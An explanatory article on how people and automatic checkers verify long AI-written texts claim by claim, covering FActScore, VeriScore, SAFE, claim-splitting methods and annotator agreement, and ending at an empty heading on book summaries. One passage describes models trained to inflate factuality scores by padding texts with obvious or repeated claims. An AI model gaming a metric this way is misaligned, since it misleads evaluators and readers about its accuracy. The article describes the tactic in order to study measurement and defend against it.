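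The right approach depends on why people disagree, which a percentage can't show. If 7 of 20 annotators flag a claim, it may contain a subtle error that the other 13 missed, or it may be a fair inference that the 7 think goes too far. In the first case, the claim is wrong and the majority label hides the error. In the second, the claim may only need clearer wording. Asking annotators to show each other their evidence can help separate the two cases, since people who overlooked something will often change their label when they see it, as the researchers who rechecked labels for Nahum and colleagues did.

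## Checking a long text claim by claim

In claim-by-claim checking, or atomic fact-checking, the checker turns the text into a list of short statements and labels each one. If the checker misses an error, the wrong label stays on the list, where someone else can correct it. Annotators who give a summary a single label, or mark whichever words look wrong to them, leave no record of what they read and accepted. Most published procedures for claim-by-claim checking follow roughly the same steps.

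### One biography, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes this biography of an invented botanist:

> Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist. She studied in Copenhagen, where she met the painter Emil Torsgaard, and joined an expedition to Greenland in 1903. The mosses she collected there made her famous across Europe. Her notebooks are a joy to read.

The annotator checks it against an encyclopedia article, which is also invented. According to the article, Varnholt was a Danish botanist who studied in Copenhagen and collected mosses on an expedition to Greenland in 1907. A handbook of alpine plants made her famous across Europe in 1912, and in 1920 her university dismissed her for falsifying records. Torsgaard does not appear in the article.

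The annotator begins by splitting the text into atomic claims. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, require that an atomic claim can't be split further without losing meaning, keeps enough information to match the original, can be verified, and makes sense without the surrounding text. The second sentence of the biography yields four claims: that Varnholt studied in Copenhagen, that she met Torsgaard there, that she joined an expedition to Greenland, and that this was in 1903. When annotators split 500 AI-written answers in Chinese this way, they got about ten claims per answer, or two per factual sentence.

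Some sentences contain nothing to check. The remark about the notebooks is an opinion, so the annotator drops it. In the Chinese answers, annotators dropped about 15% of the sentences because they were opinions, instructions, rhetorical questions or similar. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) define a verifiable claim more narrowly in *VERISCORE*, as one that describes a single event or state, together with details such as time and place that identify it. They object that earlier automatic methods extracted everything, including "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". Three people compared lists of claims from *VERISCORE* and one of those earlier methods, and preferred the *VERISCORE* list in 93% of judgements because it contained less unverifiable material.

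If the annotator kept the sentence about the notebooks, a harmless opinion would count as an error because no encyclopedia would support it. But dropping too many sentences could miss factual errors. For example, "Her 1903 expedition was a triumph" is mostly opinion, but the date may be wrong.

The annotator then rewrites each remaining claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She met the painter Emil Torsgaard there" becomes "Ilse Varnholt met the painter Emil Torsgaard in Copenhagen". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also have a language model restore missing information about time, cause and comparison. They give annotators a reference date, because the answers to 46% of the questions in their test can change over time.

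The annotator then looks for evidence. Here the annotator has one article, but many projects search the web. Niwa and colleagues checked answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They accepted evidence only from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities and newspapers. They left out two fact-checking sites, where annotators might have found a ready-made verdict. Each claim had about nine candidate pages on average.

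The annotator can now label the claims.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt was Danish | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt was a botanist | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt studied in Copenhagen | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt met the painter Emil Torsgaard in Copenhagen | Not determinable |
| Ilse Varnholt joined an expedition to Greenland | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt's expedition to Greenland took place in 1903 | Contradicted |
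| Ilse Varnholt collected mosses in Greenland | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt was famous across Europe | Supported |

The meeting with Torsgaard is hard to check because the chatbot may have invented it or the encyclopedia may have left it out. Claims like this are common. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from AI-written texts with search results. These checkers found support for 55% of the claims, a contradiction for only 3%, and inconclusive evidence for 42%.

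How these claims are counted can change the result considerably. If they count as errors, six of the eight claims about Varnholt are correct, or 75%. In *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about current events by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), fact-checkers call a claim false only when they have clear evidence against it, and true otherwise. An invented claim therefore counts as true if no source contradicts it. By that rule, seven of the eight claims are true, or 88%.

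Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators label the same claims. If only some of the annotators found evidence about a claim, they used the label of those who did. For example, if two annotators could not determine whether Varnholt met Torsgaard in Copenhagen, but the third found a letter that places the meeting in Oslo, the label would be "contradicted". Under a majority vote, the letter would not have affected the label. Niwa and colleagues used a vote only when one annotator's evidence supported a claim and another's contradicted it.

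### FActScore

The last step is to turn the labels into a score for the whole text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined a measure that researchers still use:

f(y) = (number of atomic claims in y that C supports) / (number of atomic claims in y)

Here y is the text and C is a knowledge source the researcher chooses, such as Wikipedia. An AI system's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it answers. With the encyclopedia article as C, the biography of Varnholt scores 6/8, or 75%.

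The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the statements in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the conditions reasonably well, and they warn against using the score for debatable topics.

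The formula itself has no length penalty, so a system can raise its score by writing less. The software Min and colleagues released adds a penalty by default. It multiplies the score of a text with n claims by e^(1 − 10/n) when n is below ten. For the eight claims about Varnholt, the factor is about 0.78, which lowers the score from 75% to 58%.

To test the measure, Min and colleagues asked three AI systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the result, dividing 18% of the model's claims further and merging 34%. Another group of freelancers then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. All had listed fact-checking as a skill and passed a two-hour qualification test. The work cost about $4 per biography.

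The "irrelevant" label is for claims that have nothing to do with the person or depend on an earlier false claim. "Emil Torsgaard was a painter" would be irrelevant to Varnholt's life if the two had never met. Judging by the published percentages, irrelevant claims still count against a system. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% if Min and colleagues had excluded irrelevant claims. Its answers often included search results about something else.

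Two freelancers labelled the same text in 10% of cases. They agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73 if both freelancers used the three labels at the overall rates. Agreement was weakest for PerplexityAI, the system with the highest score, perhaps because its errors were less clear-cut.

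Min and colleagues also looked at why the freelancers disagreed. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable cases, such as whether to call Gerhard Fischer an inventor when he had commercialised the metal detector but not invented it. Another 21% were mistakes. One freelancer missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, because this appeared in a table on the England team's page and not in the article about him.

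These checks reveal little about missed errors. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that freelancers had labelled unsupported, and found three of the labels were wrong. They do not report a similar check of claims labelled supported, which would include any missed errors. Most claims had only one annotator, so no second reader could have caught an error the first one missed.

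### What the score leaves out

The biography of Varnholt omits her dismissal for falsifying records, which may be the most important fact about her career. This omission does not change the biography's score. Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England. Its claims are largely accurate, but it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

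Song and colleagues try to account for omissions by rewarding texts that contain enough correct claims. Their measure, VeriScore, uses a formula from earlier work by Wei and colleagues:

F₁@K = 2PR / (P + R), where P = S / n and R = min(S / K, 1)

S is the number of supported claims, n is the total number of claims, and K is the number of supported claims a complete answer should have. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that different systems produced for the same kind of task. If K were 12, the biography of Varnholt would have P = 0.75 and R = 0.5, for a score of 60%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure.

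However, this only counts claims, so a chatbot could improve Varnholt's score by adding six true statements about moss without mentioning her dismissal. Song and colleagues also note that short, precise answers lose points when other systems write long ones.

The share of correct claims in a text doesn't show whether the errors are in important claims or minor ones. Niwa and colleagues quote an AI answer claiming that people in Japan normally have to pay to call an ambulance, when the service is free. If that were the only error in an answer with 11 claims, about the average in their test, the answer would score 91% while getting the question wrong. Niwa and colleagues therefore had annotators mark whether each claim directly answers the question, and only a quarter did. Among the claims that annotators could settle, they found about 22% of the direct answers and about 22% of the supplementary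 claims to be false.

The score also doesn't measure how claims fit together. The chatbot wrote that mosses made Varnholt famous, but according to the encyclopedia it was the handbook. When the annotator splits that sentence into "collected mosses" and "was famous", the encyclopedia supports both claims, so the error isn't counted. Song and colleagues give a similar example, a sentence in which winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Confirming the victory and the reputation does not confirm that one strengthened the other.

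Keeping such sentences whole preserves the connection but makes evidence harder to find. Claims that Song and colleagues extracted from explanatory answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies. The search results often covered parts of a long claim without connecting them, so annotators had to mark the claim inconclusive.

### SAFE against human annotators

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the labels from the FActScore study to compare people with an automatic checker called SAFE. In SAFE, a language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references, decides which claims are relevant, and looks for evidence with Google Search. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with the human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They re-examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76. They concluded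 that language models can outperform crowdsourced annotators.

If those 100 cases are representative, the human labels were wrong on at least 21% of the claims (76% of the 28% on which the two sides disagreed). With a sample of 100, the uncertainty range for that minimum is about 19% to 24%. An error rate this high is hard to reconcile with the 88% to 96% agreement between freelancers, unless they tended to make the same mistakes or the two sides were answering different questions.

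The freelancers were at some disadvantage against SAFE because they had to use English Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. A freelancer who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a true claim could be marked wrong. Wei and colleagues also had the whole web available when they judged the disagreements, so their standard matched SAFE's, and they were judging their own tool.

Wikipedia's gaps probably don't explain most of the disagreements. In the FActScore study, Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, and found support for three. Unsupported claims made up about 27% of the total, so if one in ten were true, this would explain disagreement over only about 3% of all claims, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate. Some disagreements may instead concern relevance, as Song and colleagues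 found that SAFE's relevance check removes claims that people could verify.

The crowd workers had passed a test and claimed experience in fact-checking, but they worked quickly, and for most claims nobody checked their labels. The comparison therefore shows that an automatic checker with web access can correct many labels made by one hurried person using Wikipedia. It does not show how the tool would compare with professional fact-checkers who have time and can search wherever they like, or how it would perform on other kinds of text, since Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on biographies.

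### Experts checking answers to their own questions

Few freelancers can judge a claim about esophageal cancer or the licensing of nuclear reactors. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore recruited 484 people from 32 fields, each with formal training and at least three years of work experience. The experts wrote questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about. Six AI systems, all now outdated, answered with citations, and each expert judged the answers to their own questions.

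They checked each answer one sentence at a time, rating whether the sentence was correct, whether the cited evidence supported it, and whether they considered the source reliable. They then corrected the sentence. Malaviya and colleagues considered splitting the sentences into atomic claims but decided that it would cost too much.

Experts rated correctness on a five-level scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". In many fields, they rated more than 85% of the sentences as at least probably correct, but across the systems they were certain of only slightly more than half. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be confident in so little time. Missed errors are therefore likely among the "probably correct" sentences, because an expert who finds a sentence plausible may not check it further.

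Malaviya and colleagues checked the labels in engineering and medicine, two fields in which they had expertise. They agreed with more than 85% of the experts' judgements on most of the questions. But they could see each label when deciding whether they agreed with it, which probably produces higher agreement than labelling the sentences from scratch. Only one expert had judged each answer, so the study can't show how often two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

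### How reliable people are on a single claim

People agree well when somebody has already found the evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims, each with the passage that an earlier annotator had used. Both new labels matched the original for 94% of the claims. Song and colleagues had three annotators each interpret the same search results for themselves. All three agreed on 82% of 50 claims, with a kappa of 0.73.

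These figures give little indication of whether annotators find the right evidence. If the original annotator overlooked a page that contradicts a claim, two people who read only the passage that annotator chose will confirm the mistake.

Agreement can be much lower for specialised material. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), kappa was 0.24 among lay people and 0.22 among people with biomedical expertise, so expertise did not make the labels more consistent. Two trained annotators from the research team had agreed perfectly during their practice phase, but the researchers caution that the scores are not directly comparable.

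Research reports seem to be harder still to check. The DeepFact specialists scored 60.8% on hidden test claims. When Huang and colleagues later showed them these claims, the specialists confirmed that the claims were sound, so the low score is unlikely to reflect disagreement about the right answers. The specialists could probably recognise the right answer when they saw it but had not reached it on their own.

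*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three causes of wrong labels. An ambiguous claim can lead everyone to the same mistake. Lasting differences between people, such as medical knowledge or conscientiousness, make some annotators consistently better than others. Lapses from tiredness or distraction can make the same person label the same claim differently on another day. Agreement scores don't reveal the first cause, and they can't separate the other two unless annotators label some claims twice. None of the studies above reports doing this.

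### Time and cost per claim

The cost of checking a claim varies widely, even in texts of a few hundred words or less. The table gives the cost per claim, either as reported or as calculated from the reported figures.

| | Who labels a claim | Evidence | Claims per text | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Usually one freelancer | English Wikipedia | 26–41 | $0.10–0.15 |
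| Malaviya and colleagues | One expert | Cited sources and own knowledge | About 6 (sentences) | About $0.60 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Three professionals | Up to ten web pages | About 11 | About $7.50 |

The freelancers in the FActScore study earned $15 to $25 an hour, so the $4 paid per biography covered 10 to 16 minutes of work, or roughly 15 to 35 seconds per claim. This pace is feasible because annotators can check most claims about a person against a single Wikipedia article, and can label many of them from memory if they have just read it. The experts in ExpertQA needed almost 14 minutes per answer, or 2.4 minutes per sentence, though this included judging the sources and rewriting the text.

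Checking one answer with 11 claims would cost about $85 at the rate Niwa and colleagues paid. Three people judged each claim, and they often had to look through several pages to do so, but 29% of the claims still ended up labeled "not enough information". Specialist claims in research reports can take far longer to check.

A checker who starts at the top of a long AI-generated text is likely to reach the least accurate claims last, when tired or short of time. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were significantly less accurate than those near the beginning, for all three systems. They suggest that chatbots mention well-known facts such as nationality and profession first, and that early errors lead to later ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a similar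 pattern when they asked 16 small language models for five facts at once. The models got the first fact right 51% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. Checking claims in random order would avoid leaving the least accurate ones until last, but would make it harder to follow how the claims fit together.

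## How splitting a text into claims changes its score

Claim-by-claim checking usually scores a text by the share of its claims that a source supports, so the score depends on how the text is split. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. The table shows three ways to split it.

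| Number of claims | Claims about Curie | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Three | Polish-born; physicist; won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Five | Polish-born; physicist; won a Nobel Prize; won the Nobel Prize in Physics; won a Nobel Prize in 1911 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The five claims no longer contain the error, because it was in the link between the physics prize and the year, and none of them mentions both. A checker could label all five correctly and still approve a false sentence.

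### The size of the claims

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the method of splitting a text into claims affects its FActScore. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split each one into claims in six ways. An automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia to calculate the scores.

In four of the methods, a language model followed an instruction and a few worked examples. A fifth method also gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The sixth, PredPatt, extracted fragments from the grammatical analysis, and a language model turned them into sentences.

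| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from their own sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' own | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Instruction to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Original FActScore method | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Grammatical analysis added | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Method from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

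Wanner and colleagues' method produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE method, but both gave an average score of 33.0%. Smaller claims therefore don't inflate scores in general, though they do for the Curie sentence. One likely reason is that splitting produces more false claims from invented sentences as well as more true claims from accurate ones.

However, the averages don't show how the gap between systems changes with the splitting method. GPT-4 led Alpaca 65B, a much weaker model, by 12.0 points with the WiCE method and by 7.1 points with Wanner and colleagues' method. With PredPatt, Alpaca led by 0.9 points. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers split the texts in the same way.

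Wanner and colleagues based their method on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each claim should give one property of a thing or one relation between two things. They split 21 example sentences by hand to show the model what they wanted. The examples seem to have mattered more than the instructions, because two methods with the same examples but different instructions produced nearly the same number of claims.

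Even this method did not split text nearly as finely as possible. It split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into eight claims, while the researchers got 15 by hand, including separate ones for the day, month and year. If only the day of his death were wrong, the sentence would score 93% with the manual split and 88% with the automatic one.

People and language models also split texts differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of them. When the numbers matched, the claims were very similar. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap on 500 Chinese answers split by human annotators. After seeing three examples, GPT-3.5 matched the human claims with an F1 score of only 0.11 when the wording had to be identical, and 0.36 when close matches counted. Both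 models are now obsolete, and identical wording is a strict standard, but the gap shows that even a clear definition of an atomic claim allows different ways to split the same text.

### Scoring the split itself

Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, a measure for comparing splitting methods. It is the average number of claims per text that a language model judges to follow from the sentences they came from. Their own method scored 42.3, the original FActScore method 31.7 and the WiCE method 20.0. A higher score is a sign of smaller claims and better coverage, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal number of claims for a given text. They advise looking at the claims themselves as well.

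The Curie sentence shows why DecompScore alone is a poor guide. All five claims in the longest split follow from the sentence, so that split scores 5, even though it loses the error. The split with three claims scores only 3. In *DecMetrics*, Minghui Huang (2025) similarly objects that a model could raise the score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim.

*DecMetrics* replaces the single number with three measures. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from it. Semantic entropy measures how distinct the claims are. It groups claims that imply one another and applies this formula:

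H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of claims in group C. The three-claim split of the Curie sentence has three groups of equal size, which gives a semantic entropy of about 1.10. In the five-claim split, "won a Nobel Prize" follows from both of the longer claims about prizes, so those three claims form one group. The groups then hold one, one and three claims, which gives about 0.95. Semantic entropy is slightly lower for the worse split, although correctness is perfect for both.

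Checking for completeness should expose the problem, because the five claims together do not establish that Curie won the physics prize in 1911. It is less clear whether the automatic version would detect it. Minghui Huang trained that version on incomplete splits made by deleting claims from a list, but in the Curie case every detail is still on the list and only the connection between two of them is missing.

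### Errors that splitting adds

A splitting method can also create false claims that aren't in the original text. Wanner and colleagues found that PredPatt turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wikipedia is unlikely to support either claim, so the score will probably fall. Anyone who sees only the score may then blame the model that wrote the biography for errors the splitting method introduced.

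Wanner and colleagues recommend removing every claim that does not follow from the sentence it was taken from. This raised the average FActScore for all six splitting methods by 2.6 to 4.2 points, but probably not only because it removed splitting errors. The WiCE method's score rose the most, although it lost only 0.2 claims per biography, about 1% of the total. Some of the texts were refusals, in which a model said it had no information about a person. If a refusal lost all its claims, it may have been left out of the average instead of counting as zero.

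More recent work suggests that splitting errors can be rare and mostly harmless. For *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reviewers manually checked the claims that an automatic method had made from 120 text segments. They found a problem in 11 segments (9%). The meaning shifted slightly in five, three were not fully split, two produced claims with a pronoun or similar reference that was unclear without the original text, and one produced an uninformative claim. The reviewers found no invented or missing claims.

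They then corrected the faulty splits and ran the checker again. The scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged across all 120 segments. The faulty splits therefore had little effect on the average score, but a slight shift in meaning could still matter to an editor deciding whether one particular statement is safe to publish.

### Restoring the context

How an annotator rewrites a claim to stand alone can determine whether it is judged true or false. Suppose a biography reads "Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics. She won it in 1911." Replacing "it" with "the Nobel Prize in Physics" keeps the meaning of the text, and the resulting claim is false. Writing "a Nobel Prize" instead would make the claim true but change its meaning.

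According to *DecMetrics*, *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) addresses this problem by adding context so that each claim can stand alone. It is difficult to decide how much to add, because a claim with too little context may be ambiguous, while one that includes every detail again requires the checker to judge several facts at once.

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested whether automatic checking improves when unclear sentences are rewritten to make sense on their own. They used seven datasets in which people had checked sentences against documents. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3%, while the cost of running it rose from $107 to $161. Seven smaller checkers stayed the same or got worse by up to 1.4 points.

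This result probably depends on each sentence already having a relevant document. If the document is about Marie Curie, a checker can guess who "she" is. A person or program that has to search for evidence can hardly check "She won it in 1911". Tang and colleagues also believe that restoring context is necessary in such cases, and that it may become more important as AI systems write more complex answers.

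### Trivial and repeated claims

Adding statements that nobody would dispute can raise a text's share of correct claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They trained two models to exploit this weakness. In one setting the models wrote biographies full of obvious statements, and in the other they reworded and repeated the facts most likely to be true.

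To counter this, Core selects some of the claims before anyone checks them. The method works as follows:

Maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the method keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the claim's weight. The method can't keep two claims if one implies the other, and a minimum share of the claims it keeps must follow from the sentences they came from.

The weight measures how much a claim tells the reader:

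w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a set of statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous". P(c | H) is the estimated probability that claim c is true if all we know is H. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of about 6.9. Core also excludes claims that follow from H.

For example, one split of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins contains four overlapping claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. If the year were wrong, an ordinary count would score the group 3 out of 4, or 75%. Core would score it zero, because it would keep only one of the four claims and its weights favour the most detailed one.

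The table shows how the biographies by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored with and without Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Full of obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Splitting the biographies into smaller claims did not prevent inflated scores. With Wanner and colleagues' splitting method, the obvious biographies scored 75.9% and the repetitive ones 78.1%, compared with 53.9% for the ordinary ones.

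In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the correct claims in a set of biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

An everyday chatbot would not write texts this extreme. But developers sometimes train models to raise their factuality scores, and padding is an easy way to do so. Readers would gain nothing from a score raised this way, and would have to read more before reaching a claim that might be wrong.

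Core also changes the scores of ordinary texts. In a medical test that used SAFE, the automatic checker that relies on Google Search, Core lowered the score of the ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the scores with human labels, so they cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. They argue that such labels are hard to obtain, partly because annotators often start from a language model's list of claims, which can bias them.

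Nor can Core recover the Curie error. Any selection from five true claims still scores 100%.

Leaving out claims can raise or lower a score, depending on the claims. In the manual split of the Hitchcock sentence, nine of the 15 claims concern his legacy, such as that his films inspire filmmakers. A checker who treats these nine as opinions and drops them has six claims left. If the only error is the day of his death, the score falls from 93% to 83%.

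### Small claims or whole sentences

Splitting should make errors easier to find by isolating each one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how an automatic checker can accept an unsplit sentence that is partly wrong. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of the sentence and contradicts the third, the support can outweigh the contradiction. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern among its own system's mistakes. When the splitting step left a complex statement whole, the checker tended to accept it on partial evidence.

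The benefit depends on how the separate verdicts are combined. *CREDENCE* describes its rule for this in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the majority decides, and in another, a single contradicted claim is enough to reject the sentence. When the Curie sentence is split into three claims, two of them are true, so the majority rule would accept the sentence and the strict rule would reject it.

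Tang and colleagues tested splitting on about 13,000 human-labelled claims from ten datasets. Most of the claims were sentences, which GPT-4 typically split into two to four parts. The researchers counted a sentence as supported only if every part was. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a checker from 75.3% to 75.6% and its cost from $107 to $212. The accuracy of the seven smaller checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The researchers concluded that splitting is not worth the cost until it clearly improves accuracy.

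The gain may be small partly because false alarms add up under a strict rule, such as rejecting a whole summary for one flagged sentence. Splitting has to expose enough additional errors to offset these false alarms.

Minghui Huang had the same problem with a splitting model trained to score well on the *DecMetrics* measures. Almost 99% of its claims followed from the original text, but all seven checkers did worse with them than with unsplit sentences, by up to 6.6 points. Huang attributes this to the strict rule, since some of the claims were minor and hard to verify. *DecMetrics* also cites *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) on how strongly the splitting method affects later results.

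Later work shows that splitting can help, depending on the evidence checkers receive. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that on one dataset, giving checkers separate evidence for each part of a claim raised the F1 score by about 0.06 compared with no splitting, while giving them the same evidence for every part made almost no difference. On another dataset, adding parts that had no evidence of their own lowered F1 by about 0.07.

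This could help explain why splitting did so little for Tang and colleagues, whose checkers compared every part of a sentence with the same documents. They note that splitting may still be needed to find evidence, even if it isn't needed to judge it. A search for the whole Curie sentence may return pages that confirm she was a Polish-born physicist with a Nobel Prize, but a search for the year of her physics prize is more likely to return 1903.

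Results also depend on how the parts relate to the original claim. In an experiment in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), language models checked numerical claims using yes-or-no questions about different aspects of each claim. The questions made the results worse, mainly because some concerned side issues and drew the models away from the fact in dispute. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting rule may be unsuitable because some sentences contain many more facts than others.

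Accuracy figures also don't measure how much splitting a sentence into claims helps an editor find the error. Tang and colleagues give the example of a summary in which airlines say that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, and experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects only the one about labour. From a verdict on the whole sentence, an editor can see only that something is wrong, but when the sentence is split into four claims, the editor can see that the false one is that experts reject the weather excuse.

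Sentences take less work to check than small claims and preserve the connections between facts. A checker can use both, finding evidence with small claims and then judging whether the sentence as written is true. The evidence on the two prizes would then expose the error in the Curie sentence, even with the five-claim split. This seems a sensible safeguard, though it adds work for each sentence.

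All these comparisons used automatic checkers, so they do not show which size of claim helps people catch the most errors. The closest evidence from people comes from *LONGEVAL* and STORYSUMM. It is mixed, and neither study varied the size of the claims within a sentence.

Splitting may also help or hurt people for different reasons than it does programs. Someone who reads the Curie sentence might accept the date because everything else fits, just as people accept Moses in a question about the Ark. A separate claim about the year of the physics prize would draw attention to the mistake. But a long list of obvious claims could tire the checker before the important one appears.

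### True claims that add up to a false story

Judging claims separately cannot detect some errors. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story about Amy, Mike and John. In the true version, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version contains the same events, all of which took place, but puts the outing with John first, so the outing appears to have provoked the violence.

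Zheng and colleagues built a test set, MontageLie, to find out whether automatic checkers notice such changes. They started with 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. The source texts averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. A language model listed the events of each summary in order, and the researchers shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as if it had happened after the previous one.

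The measure of difficulty was the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of them. The easiest versions had 80% to 90% of their pairs reversed, and the hardest had 5% to 15%.

The table shows the results as ROC AUC, on which a checker that guesses gets about 50%.

| Checker | What it judges | Easiest versions | Hardest versions | Average |
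|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Atomic claims | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than chance. GPT-4o mini, the same model that checked the claims for FActScore, scored about 14 points higher when it read the summary whole, but it still often failed to recognise the misleading version. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better with whole texts, but a better model would not help FActScore because the method does not take order into account.

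Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, separates descriptions from events, then checks each statement and whether the events appear in the right order. They report that it beat existing methods based on claims or sentences by over 8%. If this means percentage points, as elsewhere in their paper, DoveScore did about as well as GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary. The only relation between statements that it checks is the order of events, so it could miss a false cause implied by placing a company's layoffs next to an unrelated fall in profits.

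Two people reviewed 200 of the misleading summaries. They found that 96% to 100% had a different meaning from the correct version and 94% to 98% read smoothly, depending on the difficulty. But they were comparing each summary with the correct version, so the review does not show how many readers would notice the changed order without seeing that version.

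## Length and time in checking book summaries and research reports

Checking a text claim by claim takes longer as the text grows, because each claim needs evidence. The length of the source matters too. A summary of a novel may have only 450 words, but the checker has to know a 90,000-word book to judge it. A research report is itself long and draws on many other documents. Longer texts also usually contain more errors to miss, but it is harder to establish whether people become worse at noticing each error.

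### More errors and a lower catch rate

Suppose a checker catches each error in a text with probability r, whatever happens with the others. The chance of catching all n errors is then:

rⁿ

If a checker has an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, their chance of catching every error is 80% in a text with one error, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The checker is equally skilled in all three cases. To have an 80% chance of finding all ten errors, they would need to catch about 98% of errors.

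A different claim is that r falls in longer texts, perhaps because people get tired or forget earlier passages. If r dropped to 60% in the text with ten errors, the checker would miss four on average instead of two, and the chance of catching all ten would be 0.6%. But the number of missed errors rises with length even if r stays the same, so a higher count is not evidence that r fell. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare the share of errors that people catch in short and long texts, using equally hard errors in both.

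The formula also assumes that all checkers are equally good at catching errors. If half of them caught every error and the other half caught 60%, the average would still be 80%, but a randomly chosen checker would find all ten errors about half the time.

A deadline can lower the share of errors a checker finds, even if the checker doesn't get tired. Someone with two hours can spend three minutes on each of 40 claims, but only 18 seconds on each of 400.

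### Summaries of whole books

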